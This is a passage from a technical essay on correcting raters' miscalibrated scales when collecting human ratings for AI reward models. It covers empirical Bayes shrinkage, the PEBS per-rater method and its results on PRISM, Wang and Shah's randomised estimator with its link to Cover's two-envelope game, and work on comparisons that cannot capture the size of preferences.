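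Shrinkage can improve estimates from pairwise comparisons as well as from ratings. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2018) applies it to the Bradley-Terry model. The method fits each item's quality in the usual way, estimates how uncertain the fitted qualities are, and shrinks them accordingly. This uncertainty is harder to describe than it is for separate measurements, because each comparison depends on two items. American football teams, for example, mostly play others in their own conference, so a season's results may rank two teams from the same conference well but give little information about how teams from different conferences compare. The shrunk estimates predicted outcomes better than the usual ones in online comparison surveys and several sports.

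The method is harder to apply to reward-model datasets, because they usually contain no comparisons between responses to different prompts, and most responses appear only once. Developers would have to combine the method with the pooling that reward models already do.

Researchers have also used shrinkage in reinforcement learning, for a different purpose. Developers often subtract a baseline from each reward, usually the average reward for that prompt, to make updates to the model less noisy. But a model may write only a few responses to each prompt, which makes the average noisy too. Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, shrink each prompt's average towards the average for the whole batch when training a component of an image generator. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*,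 do the same for language models that solve mathematical problems, where a program checks the answers. Both teams report steadier training and better results. However, a better baseline only helps the model learn from the rewards it receives, and doesn't correct their magnitudes if those are wrong.

### Why the model needs a rater term

Both of these uses reduce random noise. Miscalibration is a bias, so more ratings from the same lenient rater do not average it away. Shrinkage can reduce the effect of a rater's bias only if the statistical model includes a parameter for that rater.

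Suppose the rater with the +12 offset scores response A, whose quality is 60, and the rater with the −13 offset scores response B, whose quality is 65. Assume for simplicity that both measured offsets are exact and the ratings contain no other noise.

| Method | Response A (quality 60) | Response B (quality 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 72 | 52 |
| Shrink both ratings towards their mean, $w=0.8$ | 70 | 54 |
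| Subtract each rater's full offset | 60 | 65 |
| Subtract 0.86 of the offset | 61.7 | 63.2 |
| Subtract 0.72 of the offset | 63.4 | 61.3 |

Shrinking the responses' scores brings them closer together but leaves the worse response 16 points ahead. Collecting more ratings from the same two raters would widen the gap, because $V$ would fall, $w$ would rise towards 1, and the scores would move back towards 72 and 52.

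Subtracting 0.86 of each rater's offset restores the order, but the gap is 1.5 points instead of 5. Subtracting 0.72 doesn't even restore the order. Shrinkage leaves some of the bias in place because a measured offset could be wrong, and a full correction would then add an error. This reduces error on average across raters, but here the measurements happened to be perfect, so the full correction was best.

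A rater's average may be high because the rater is lenient or because the responses were good. To measure the rater's offset, developers also need either responses that several raters have scored or some other estimate of how good each response is.

### A test on 1,394 raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes the second route and uses a reward model as the common reference. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It assumes that rater $j$'s rating of response $i$ is

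$$y_{ij}=a_j\hat r_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's score, $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the rater's slope and offset, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. A rater with a slope of 10 adds 10 points to a rating for each extra unit of reward.

The method has the following steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each rater with enough ratings, fit a straight line from the reward model's scores to that rater's ratings by ordinary least squares.
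3. Calculate the sampling variance $V_j$ of each rater's slope. It is the noise variance divided by the number of ratings and by the variance of the reward scores that the rater's responses received.
4. Estimate $t^2$ by subtracting the average $V_j$ from the variance of the fitted slopes, and use zero if the result is negative.
5. Average the slopes across raters, giving more weight to those with a smaller $V_j$.
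6. Move each rater's slope towards this average, keeping a share $w_j=t^2/(t^2+V_j)$ of the difference.
7. Do the same for the offsets.

Raj's main data come from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, rated responses from 0 to 100 and chose between them. Each person has a permanent identifier, so researchers can group a person's ratings across conversations. Raj trained the reward model, based on the open language model Qwen2.5-7B, on 26,876 comparisons. It predicted 64% of choices by people it had not been trained on. He then fitted lines for the 1,394 participants with at least six ratings. The most ratings from any one of them was 144.

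To test the fit, Raj divided each person's ratings into five parts, fitted the line on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part. The error is the root mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Prediction method | Error | Change from one common line |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
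| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each rater. Shrinking the lines lowers the error by a further 0.4 points, but the shrunk line was more accurate than the unshrunk one for 77.3% of raters. All four errors are large, and even the best method typically misses by 23 points, more than a fifth of the scale.

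Most of the gain also comes from shrinking the offsets. When Raj shrank only the offsets, the error fell by 7.46%, and when he shrank only the slopes, it fell by 0.74%. Raters' offsets had an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points (a variance of 115.7). With his noise estimate of 23.5 points, the formula for $w$ implies that a rater with 6 ratings keeps about 56% of their measured difference from the average offset, and a rater with 144 ratings keeps about 97%. Slopes are harder to measure. For the raters with the least information, $V_j$ is about four times $t^2$, so they keep only a fifth of their measured difference from the average slope.

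In simulations with 1,394 raters, estimating $t^2$ from the data raised the error in the slopes by only about 0.2% compared with using the true value. Raj proves a bound on the extra error, but for a version of the method that estimates $t^2$ from a separate set of raters.

### Few ratings, later ratings and unusual raters

When a person has given no ratings, PEBS uses the common line. With about three ratings it predicts worse than the common line, and from five onwards it predicts better. Separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 ratings per person to match the common line. Shrinkage therefore reduces the number of ratings required by a factor of four, but it doesn't help with people who rate only one or two responses. If $t^2$ and $V_j$ were known exactly, shrinkage should never do worse on average than the common line, so the loss near three ratings presumably comes from estimating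 these two quantities badly.

PEBS also assumes that a person's line stays the same over time. To check this, Raj sorted the ratings by time, fitted the lines on the first 80% and predicted the last 20%. The error was still 7.55% lower than with the common line, so any drift during the study was too small to cancel the benefit.

The gain fell to 5.88% for conversations left out of the fit entirely. Ratings within a conversation probably resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the rater's general habits, such as the topic or the first response the person happened to get. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users by learned types and requires more computation for each prediction, achieved 8.13% on this harder test.

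As in Stein's theorem, the method makes predictions worse for some individuals. PEBS predicted ratings better than the common line did for 1,002 of the 1,394 raters and worse for the other 392 (28.1%). Raj points out that the method shrinks estimates most for people with few ratings. If these people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, it will treat their unusual ratings as noise and move their estimates towards everyone else's. He recommends checking for this before using the results. Shrinking towards the average of each person's demographic group, similar to Stein's use of separate groups, might not help much, because age, region, education, politics and fluency in English had no clear relationship with raters' slopes or offsets. Gender was related to the offset but explained under 2% of the variation.

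### Where the method transferred and where it failed

PEBS worked about as well on PluriHarms, where it reduced the error by 9.66%. In this dataset, 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful responses were. With an average of 150 ratings per person, the lines needed little shrinking, so most of the gain must again come from fitting each rater separately. The gain was only 1.21% on OASST2, where Raj grouped the data by author.

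Raj also derives a formula that uses a small pilot sample to predict the gain. Its inputs are the estimated variation between raters, the noise and the number of ratings per person. On four datasets with continuous ratings, the predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. On MultiPref, where people express preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%.

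Raj's explanation is that the formula assumes a normal distribution, which answers on a five-point scale do not have, and he suggests models designed for such answers. HelpSteer2 and Reflection's data also use five-point scales, so his explanation may apply to them too. But MultiPref records preferences between two responses, so PEBS's failure on it doesn't prove that PEBS would fail on five-point ratings of single responses.

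The worst failures came from HelpSteer2, but they don't involve people's scales either. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, as if they were raters. He trained reward models on the coherence ratings and measured how much PEBS reduced their error in predicting coherence.

| Base model | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 42% lower |
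| Mistral-Small-22B | 20% lower, with a wide margin of error |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 110% higher |
| Llama-3-8B | 171% higher |

In the two failures, the reward model's scores were bunched together. This fits the formula for $V_j$, since a line's slope is hard to estimate when the points have nearly the same horizontal position. Five pseudo-raters are also very few for estimating how much raters vary. On people's ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS improved results with each of three reward models, one based on a smaller Llama model. The failures are better evidence that PEBS depends on the reward model's quality than that it fails for some model families.

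### The order of responses within each rater

PEBS cannot improve pair accuracy (Raj's Proposition 1), because a line with a positive slope leaves the order of the reward model's scores unchanged. One rater out of 1,394 had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but pair accuracy was 68.34% with and without it.

This limit applies because PEBS corrects the reward model's output one rater at a time. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the correction did change the order, because it adjusted ratings from different raters before anyone compared them. A developer who corrected the ratings before training a reward model on them could therefore improve pair accuracy too.

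PEBS can improve measures that depend on the size of the gaps. It reduced the average Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of cases produced the improvement. By the model's formula, the improvement should come from the raters' slopes, because when one rater judges both responses, the offset cancels out of the difference and leaves $a_j(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)$. Raj instead attributes the improvement to raters with unusual offsets.

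In the first of two further experiments on training language models, Raj relabelled the comparisons using PEBS-corrected rewards and trained language models directly on the new labels. On comparisons by people outside the training set, pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points for one model and by an average of 12.90 points over seven training runs for another. He notes that Proposition 1 does not apply here, because both the training labels and the resulting model change.

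It is harder to tell how much of this comes from correcting the raters. If the new label for a pair is the response with the higher corrected score, by Proposition 1 the uncorrected reward model would have produced the same label. The benefit could come from replacing people's inconsistent choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare these results with those obtained using the uncorrected model's labels.

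The second experiment used reinforcement learning on PRISM. With the uncorrected reward, training collapsed once the language model reached a KL distance of 1 or more from its starting point. With the corrected reward, training did not collapse, and the model finished 2.16 points ahead on a separate judge's score. One would expect better magnitudes to help in this way, but the correction may simply have compressed the rewards. In the objective $J$, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the weight that keeps the language model near its starting point. Compressed rewards would therefore have kept the model closer to that point even if the correction contained no useful information about raters.

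### Predicting a rating and measuring quality

PEBS predicts the number a rater will give, whereas a reward model is supposed to measure how good the response is. For example, a rater who gives every response an 80 is perfectly predictable, but their scores contain no information about quality.

Much of the PRISM result is of this kind. Raj found that the gain from offsets appears even when he shuffles the reward model's scores among the responses. It comes from knowing that one person usually gives ratings around 80 and another around 60. Only the gain from slopes, about one percentage point, depends on the scores being related to the responses.

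Knowing raters' habits is still useful if developers take the next step, which is to run the line backwards. An estimate of a response's quality from one rating is

$$\frac{y_{ij}-\hat b_j}{\hat a_j}.$$

Developers could average these estimates over raters and train a new reward model on them. Raj's experiments do not include this step, which is harder than it looks.

The offset may reflect what a rater asked about as well as how lenient they are. PRISM's participants had their own conversations, and Bradley-Terry rewards have no common zero across prompts. If the reward model scores all responses about cookery 2 units too low, someone who asks mainly about cookery will seem lenient. Raj trained the reward model with a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, which should reduce this problem but can't guarantee the same zero for every topic.

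Slopes are even more ambiguous. A low slope may mean that a person uses only the middle of the scale, or that they use all of it but disagree with the reward model about which responses are good. Raj reports that most of the variation in slopes on PRISM reflects differences in what people value, and little reflects noise in their ratings. If a person's slope is close to zero because their values differ, dividing their ratings by it would turn that disagreement into an enormous apparent difference in quality.

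The method also relies on the Bradley-Terry model's reward gaps for its unit of magnitude, and those gaps may be wrong. In the previous section's example, many raters missed a dangerous dose of a medicine, so the model scored the safe response only 0.4 higher. If the average rater's line rises by 10 points per unit of reward, PEBS predicts that the two responses' ratings will differ by 4 points. If they actually differ by 30 points on average, PEBS treats the other 26 as noise.

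Those 26 points are the magnitude that the reward model lacks. If many raters independently score a response far below what their lines predict, the response is most likely worse than the reward model's score suggests. A reward model trained on corrected ratings could learn this. The most useful information in the ratings may therefore be the part that PEBS leaves unexplained, with the raters' lines making one person's deviations comparable with another's.

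A direct test would correct a few people's ratings, average them for each response, and check whether those averages predict the average rating from a large separate group better than uncorrected averages do. PluriHarms would suit this test because many people rated the same responses. The PRISM experiments instead predict the same person's next rating, which a method can do better by reproducing that person's bias as well as by recognising a good response.

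Even a successful test would support only corrections like those PEBS makes, which assume that every rater's scale is linear. Adjusting the slope and offset can't correct a curved scale, however many ratings the rater provides, and survey research (covered in a later section) suggests that some scales are curved. Wang and Shah's theorem covers curved scales because it allows any monotone distortion, but it concerns only the order of the items.

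## The case that scores beat rankings even when the distortion is unknown

Shrinkage helps when raters' scales are roughly linear and each rater has given more than a handful of ratings. Wang and Shah studied whether scores are useful when neither condition holds. In their hardest case, each rater scores a single item, and all that is known about the raters' scales is that better items get higher scores. One score per rater gives no ranking, but Wang and Shah proved that these scores still help to pick the better item, however much the raters' scales differ.

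### Two items, two raters and a coin flip

The simplest version has two items with different qualities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two raters with calibration functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, which can be any strictly increasing functions. To make the result as strong as possible, Wang and Shah let an imaginary opponent choose the functions and the qualities. A fair coin flip then decides which rater scores which item.

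Someone who sees only rankings learns nothing here, since a ranking of one item is empty, and can only guess. Wang and Shah's estimator (a rule that turns the scores into an answer) uses the gap between the scores, $g=|y_1-y_2|$. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(g)}{2},$$

where $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. One choice is $w(g)=g/(1+g)$. The estimator then picks the higher-scored item 75% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if the gap is 9.

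Suppose the items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. Rater 1 reports the exact quality and rater 2 adds 1.

| Result of the coin flip | Score of better item | Score of worse item | Gap | Chance of picking the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 scores the better item | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Rater 2 scores the better item | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

The estimator is right 56.7% of the time on average. When the lenient rater has the better item, leniency and quality add up, so the gap between the scores is large and the estimator is right four times in five. They partly cancel out when the lenient rater has the worse item, so the gap is small and the estimator is wrong only two times in three.

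Wang and Shah prove that the average is above 50% for every pair of qualities and every pair of increasing functions. They call this strict uniform dominance, which means that one estimator has a lower expected error than another in every permitted case. This standard is stricter than a lower average error or a lower worst-case error, since an estimator could meet either of those and still do worse than guessing for some raters.

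### Why the gap carries information

Let item 1 be the better one. Write $D$ for its score minus the other item's score when rater 1 scores it, and $D'$ for the same difference when rater 2 scores it:

$$D=f_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2),\qquad D'=f_2(x_1)-f_1(x_2).$$

Adding the two and regrouping gives

$$D+D'=\big[f_1(x_1)-f_1(x_2)\big]+\big[f_2(x_1)-f_2(x_2)\big]>0.$$

Each bracket is the number of points by which one rater would separate the two items, and both are positive because the functions are increasing. So if either $D$ or $D'$ is negative, the other is positive and larger in absolute value, as in the example, where they are −0.5 and 1.5.

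Now write $W(d)$ for the chance that the estimator picks item 1 when item 1's score is higher by $d$. This chance rises with $d$, and $W(d)+W(-d)=1$. Since $D$ is greater than $-D'$,

$$W(D)>W(-D')=1-W(D'),$$

and therefore $W(D)+W(D')>1$. The coin makes the two assignments equally likely, so the estimator succeeds with probability $\tfrac12[W(D)+W(D')]$, which is more than one half.

The proof assumes only that the calibration functions are increasing, so the result also holds for curved scales. It does require that a coin flip decide which rater gets which item. If an opponent could always give the worse item to the lenient rater, the estimator's accuracy in the example would be only 33.3%.

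The result also holds when the scores are noisy, although noise can make the advantage smaller. In an appendix, Wang and Shah add a random error to every score, drawn independently from the same distribution. That distribution can be anything, and the estimator does not require knowledge of it. The difference between the two errors has the same distribution under both assignments, so the inequality still holds after averaging.

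### Cover's two-envelope strategy

The result is related to an older one. In 1987 the information theorist Thomas Cover described a game in which one player writes two different numbers on two slips of paper. The other player takes a slip at random, reads it, and says whether its number is the larger. Surprisingly, the second player can be right more than half the time by drawing a random threshold from a distribution that covers the whole number line, such as the normal. The player calls the number on the slip the larger if it is above the threshold, and the smaller otherwise.

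Gnedin (2016), in *Guess the Larger Number*, traces the idea to earlier work by the statisticians David Blackwell and Bruce Hill, and explains why it works. If the threshold falls above both numbers or below both, the player is right half the time. If it falls between them, the player is certain to be right. With $a$ and $b$ for the smaller and larger number, and $F(t)$ for the chance that the threshold is at most $t$, the player wins with probability

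$$\frac12+\frac{F(b)-F(a)}{2}.$$

Picking the better item is the same game. Rater 1's score minus rater 2's is higher when rater 1 has the better item. In the example, the difference is either −0.5 or −1.5, and the coin flip determines which one we see. Anyone who could tell whether it was the larger of the two would know which item is better. The function $W$, which takes the place of $F$, equals 0.333 at −0.5 and 0.2 at −1.5. The estimator beats guessing by half the gap between these values, or 6.7 percentage points.

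The link helps in choosing $w$. Gnedin shows that a rule of this kind beats guessing against every pair of numbers exactly when $F$ is strictly increasing. If $F$ also runs from 0 to 1, no other rule does at least as well against every pair and better against some. The function $g/(1+g)$ meets both conditions. A function that levels off at 0.5 fails the second, and doubling it would double its advantage over guessing. But infinitely many functions meet both conditions, and none is best against every pair.

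The coin flip matters as much in Cover's game as it does for raters. *A Generalized Cover's Problem* (Diamond, 2018) contrasts the game with one in which no strategy can beat even odds. In that game, the first player writes a number and shows it, then decides at random whether the hidden number will be higher or lower. The visible number gives no information about the answer because the answer has not been decided when the number is written. Cover's player can beat even odds because both numbers exist before the random choice, just as the qualities and the raters' scales are fixed before the coin assigns the items. Diamond also extends the strategy to $n$ numbers. A player who places them one at a time, and sees each number after placing it correctly, can get the whole order right with a probability above $1/n!$.

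Even a single yes-or-no observation can be enough to do better than chance. Suppose one coin lands heads 70% of the time and another 50%. Someone who flips one of them at random, then guesses that it is the 70% coin if it lands heads and the 50% coin if it lands tails, will be right 60% of the time. *The Blackwell-Cover Guessing Strategy for Arbitrary Probability Spaces* (2026) extends this strategy to arbitrary probability spaces, and finds that one well-known strategy with two observations has the same chance of success as the strategy with one. For AI responses, the equivalent of the coin flip is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a randomly chosen user who saw only one of two responses.

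### How small the advantage can be

The theorem promises more than 50%, but not any particular amount more. If rater 2 adds 100 instead of 1, the gap is 99.5 under one assignment and 100.5 under the other. The function $w$ hardly changes between those values, and the estimator succeeds 50.002% of the time. With $w(g)=g/(1+g)$, a difference in quality of $\Delta$ and an offset $b$ larger than $\Delta$, the advantage over guessing is

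$$\frac{\Delta}{2\left[(1+b)^2-\Delta^2\right]},$$

so it falls roughly with the square of the offset. At an offset of 100, it would take more than 400 million independent pairs for the expected surplus of right answers to equal one standard deviation of chance variation.

Someone who knew that offsets were around 100 could raise their success rate to almost 75% by choosing a $w$ that stays close to 0 up to a gap of 100 and then jumps close to 1. But an opponent who knew this could pick other offsets. Gnedin shows that the player who writes the numbers can keep the other player's advantage as small as they like, whatever strategy that player uses.

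The opponent needs many possible numbers to do this, and real rating scales have few. In Gnedin's version with whole numbers from 1 to $m+1$, the guessing player can guarantee a success rate of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2m}$. *Online Ordinal Problems* (2022) examines how many different integers an opponent needs to make the numbers almost useless in a wider family of problems. For $n$ items, that number can grow as fast as a tower of $n-1$ exponents, but people who score candidates or papers mostly use whole numbers below 100.

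On a five-point scale, the difference between two raters' scores is always between −4 and 4, so a straight line, $w(g)=g/4$, can cover the whole range. If rater 1 would separate the two items by $s_1$ points and rater 2 by $s_2$ points, the success rate is then

$$\frac12+\frac{s_1+s_2}{16}.$$

The success rate does not depend on the raters' offsets. If a strict rater would give the items 2 and 1 and a lenient rater would give them 5 and 4, the success rate is 62.5%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 16 becomes 400, so if two raters would each separate the items by 10 points, the success rate is 55%.

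Raters give more ties on a short scale, however, and if neither rater would score the items differently, the scores cannot help. Wang and Shah note that their results extend to scales with a fixed set of levels, but that "better than guessing" sometimes weakens to "at least as good". They leave open how many levels a scale should have.

### What randomising gains and costs

The estimator flips a weighted coin even after it has both scores. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule strictly uniformly dominates guessing, so a guarantee of this kind requires some randomness.

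The obvious rule is to pick the item with the higher score. If both qualities lie between 0 and 1 and rater 2 adds 1, this rule always picks rater 2's item, which is the better one half the time. Any other deterministic rule must pick the lower-scored item for at least one pair of scores. The opponent can then choose two accurate raters and two items that receive those scores, so the rule gets at least one of the two assignments wrong and succeeds at most half the time. Wang and Shah (2020), in *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, explain that a deterministic rule gives only one answer and has no protection when miscalibration makes that answer wrong, while a randomised rule balances the good cases against the bad.

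The obvious rule, picking the higher score, is still right under at least one of the two assignments, because $D$ and $D'$ cannot both be negative. Without noise, it therefore never does worse than guessing, and it is always right if the raters' offsets differ by less than the items' qualities do. If both raters in the example were accurate, it would succeed every time, while the randomised estimator would succeed only 66.7% of the time.

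Wang and Shah measured this drawback in a simulation with qualities drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They used $w(g)=\gamma g/(1+\gamma g)$ and varied γ from about 0.001 to about 1,000. A small γ makes the estimator guess almost at random, and a large γ makes it almost always pick the higher score. They compared its error rate with that of guessing, both when the two raters are accurate and when one of them adds 1.

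| Rule | Error reduction, accurate raters | Error reduction, one rater adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0% | 0% |
| Randomised estimator, γ = 1 | about 25% | about 9% |
| Pick the higher score | 100% | 0% |

The improvement under bias is highest at γ = 1. The figures in the middle row are approximate; the exact averages are 22.7% and 9.0%, which correspond to success rates of 61.4% and 54.5%. Compared with the obvious rule, setting γ = 1 therefore raises the success rate by 4.5 percentage points when the rater is biased, where the obvious rule gains nothing, but lowers it by nearly 39 points when the raters are accurate. A developer would have to expect severe miscalibration most of the time to accept this tradeoff. Values of γ above 1 make both the gain and the loss smaller.

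### More raters for each item

In A/B testing, companies show two web designs to different groups of users, so each user sees only one design and rankings again contain no information. Wang and Shah model this by randomly splitting an even number of raters, $m$, into two halves, each of which scores one item. Averaging doesn't reliably cancel out the differences between raters' scales. For any number of raters, there are cases where comparing the mean scores does no better than guessing. The same is true of comparing medians and of a sign test, which pairs up the scores and picks the item that wins more pairs.

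Their counterexample gives the raters offsets of 0, 1, 2 and so on, except for the last rater, whose offset is $m(m-1)/2$. With six raters, the offsets are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15, and both items' qualities lie between 0 and 1. Whichever item the last rater scores has the higher mean. The medians and pairwise wins also depend only on who scored which item, because no two raters' scores overlap. Adding raters does not help, because the opponent can give them even larger offsets.

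Wang and Shah get a guarantee by pairing each score for one item with a score for the other, applying the two-item estimator to every pair, and taking a majority vote. The estimator is right more than half the time on each pair, and its coin flips are independent across pairs, so the majority vote is also right more than half the time.

The counterexample is extreme, however, and ordinary miscalibration does average out. Suppose that half of 102 raters are accurate, the other half add 1, and the items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. The difference between the items' mean scores is typically within about 0.1 of the true 0.5, so comparing means almost certainly identifies the better item. The majority vote, with $w(g)=g/(1+g)$, identifies it about 96% of the time. The vote does better when a few raters' offsets are large enough to outweigh everyone else's scores, which is much harder on a scale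 of 1 to 5.

Wang and Shah simulated three patterns of offsets: one rater with a huge offset, offsets that rise steadily from rater to rater, and the two combined. Their estimator beat guessing in all three. None of the standard methods can beat guessing in the combined pattern, which is the counterexample.

### Ranking many items

Only the theorem for ranking directly compares scores with informative rankings. There are more than two items, and each rater scores one randomly chosen pair. The raters' rankings are informative, but they usually don't contain enough information to determine the full order.

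Suppose one rater finds A better than C, and another finds B better than C. The orders A, B, C and B, A, C both fit, and rankings alone give no reason to prefer either. Scores do give a reason, because the two-item estimator can compare the first rater's score for A with the second rater's score for B.

Wang and Shah's algorithm does this throughout a ranking:

1. Start with any order that agrees with all the raters' comparisons.
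2. Go down the list and look at each pair of neighbours. If swapping them would contradict no comparison, and both have scores, draw one score for each at random.
3. Let the two-item estimator decide whether to swap them.
4. Set aside all other scores from the two raters involved, and move on to the next pair that includes neither item.

If $T$ orders fit the comparisons and all orders were equally likely beforehand, no method that uses only rankings can find the right order with probability above $1/T$. Suppose the algorithm finds $\ell$ pairs it could swap. Those pairs alone account for $2^\ell$ of the $T$ orders. Flipping a coin for each pair would get them all right with probability $1/2^\ell$. The estimator does better than a coin flip on every pair, so its overall chance of finding the right order is above $1/T$. The algorithm therefore strictly uniformly dominates every ordinal method.

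This result counts a ranking as wrong if any two items are out of place, which is a strict standard for a long list. In a second appendix, Wang and Shah use two gentler measures. The Kendall-tau distance is the number of pairs in the wrong order, much like the pair accuracy that developers use for reward models. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each item is from its correct position. For any ordinal method, they construct a score-based method with lower expected error on both measures. It finds two items that nobody compared directly and that have identical records against all the others, then uses scores to order them.

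In a third appendix, Wang and Shah drop the assumption that all orders are equally likely and let the opponent choose the true ranking as well. No method can then beat every ordinal method in every case, because one that always put item 1 first, for example, could be exactly right if the opponent chose that order. They therefore make a narrower claim, that a method using scores beats picking at random among the orders that fit the comparisons, which is the best that rankings allow in the worst case.

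The improvement is small for long lists. Wang and Shah ran simulations with half of all possible pairs scored, and measured the Kendall-tau distance. Scores always helped, but by less as the number of items grew, because the algorithm only swaps neighbours, so an item 20 places too low moves up by one place at most. Wang and Shah believe better algorithms are possible for long lists.

All of these simulations used linear distortions. The A/B tests used offsets alone, and the ranking test gave each rater a random slope and offset. The theorem also covers curved scales, but the simulations do not show how large the advantage would be on those scales. Later work on peer review has mostly assumed linear distortions too. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates 100 raters with linear distortions, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses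 a model in which raters differ only in their offsets.

### The debt to Stein

Wang and Shah write that their original inspiration was Stein's result and empirical Bayes, specifically the idea of estimating the two items jointly instead of one at a time. Like Stein's, their guarantee is that the expected error is lower in every case, though by a margin that can become tiny.

The estimators themselves have little in common. The James-Stein estimator is deterministic, shrinks measurements and returns a number for every quantity. Wang and Shah's estimator is randomized and returns an order, without shrinking anything or estimating anything about the raters. It also works with two items, while Stein's theorem requires at least three.

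A developer might still hope to recover magnitudes indirectly, by using the estimator to turn different raters' scores into artificial comparisons and then fitting a reward model to them. If $w(g) = \tanh(g/2)$, the estimator picks response 1 with probability $\sigma(y_1-y_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with raw scores in place of rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model would tend to order the responses correctly but get the size of the gaps wrong. In the worked example, over many random assignments, the better response would win 56.7% of the artificial comparisons, and the model would infer a reward gap of 0.27. If rater 2 added 100 instead of 1, the better response would win 50.002% of the time and the inferred gap would be 0.0001. The two responses are the same in both cases, so the inferred gap partly measures how much the raters' scales differ.

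### Where the theorem applies

Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their claims. Their proof requires a person's scores to agree with the ranking that person would give, and in such tasks they may not. They had in mind peer review and in-person laboratory A/B tests. Ratings of AI responses may also fail to meet this requirement. In Bansal and colleagues' data, ratings and comparisons often disagreed, although they did not always come from the same person.

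The theorem also adds little in datasets such as HelpSteer2, where each rater's scores already order the two responses to a prompt. It is more useful for comparing responses to different prompts, where Bradley-Terry rewards have no common zero. If developers assign prompts to raters at random, the theorem implies that the ratings contain some information about which of two answers to different prompts is better, as long as raters apply one standard of quality to both.

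Wang and Shah suggest that conferences randomise decisions near the acceptance line, with better odds for papers with higher scores, because small differences in score there may come from the reviewers' scales rather than the papers. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), several computer science conferences have recently used randomised selection. These lotteries are a response to uncertainty in general, though, so their use doesn't test the theorem.

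Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) pose a more serious challenge in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*. They object that the theorem depends on worst-case assumptions and on each rater judging at most two items. When raters judge more items and share some of them, much stronger results are possible. Their method searches for the qualities and calibration functions that explain all the scores with the least noise. The user can require the functions to be straight lines, curves that bend only one way, or simply increasing.

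If the scales are linear and the scores contain no noise, two shared items are enough to put one rater's scores on another's scale. Suppose rater 1 gives items B and C a 4 and an 8, and rater 2 gives them a 5 and a 7. Rater 2's scores are then half of rater 1's plus 3, so a 6 from rater 2 for a new item D corresponds to a 6 from rater 1. The two raters' scores can now be treated as one rater's, and a third rater who shares two items with either of them can be added in the same way. Tan and colleagues prove that this process recovers every item's quality, up to a common slope and offset, if and only if it can reach all the items.

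Tan and colleagues' method can recover the ratios of the gaps, and so the magnitude that Wang and Shah's estimator cannot provide. In their simulations, it also beat earlier methods on noisy scores, and it worked better when it made more correct assumptions about the shape of the scales. But exact recovery is proved only for straight-line scales and scores without noise.

Wang and Shah leave open the problem of finding an estimator that keeps their guarantee for arbitrary distortions and does better when the distortions are simple. Part of the solution follows from their theorem. Suppose a developer first corrects each rater's scores with a line that has a positive slope, such as the shrunk lines in Raj's method, and calculates those lines from other ratings. Each corrected score is still an increasing function of quality, so the guarantee still holds.

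In the worked example, if rater 2 adds 10 points, the estimator's success rate is 50.2%. A correction that removes 86% of that offset raises the rate to 54.5%. If the correction has the wrong sign and adds 8.6 points to the offset, the rate falls to 50.07%, which is still better than guessing.

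## The case for asking people how strong their preference is

Wang and Shah's estimator helps rank responses, and Raj's method takes its unit of magnitude from a Bradley-Terry model. Neither measures how much better people think one response is than another. Some researchers conclude that developers should ask people this directly. They argue that training improves answers to some prompts while worsening answers to others, and that rankings alone can't show which of these tradeoffs are worth making.

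### Trades between prompts

A language model uses one set of weights for every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, observed this during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but 27% of them had a higher loss than at the start.

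The main example compares two language models on three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 units per prompt. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is worth far more in total.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always pick the best of the available language models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with one model better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Suppose two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so however many comparisons an algorithm is given, it must choose the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one of them.

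The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed fact, so it does not cover magnitudes inferred from how often people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum reject such magnitudes because people may agree as much about a spelling error as about harmful medical advice.

They also work out exactly which magnitudes training needs. Two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same preferences between language models if and only if

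$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0,$$

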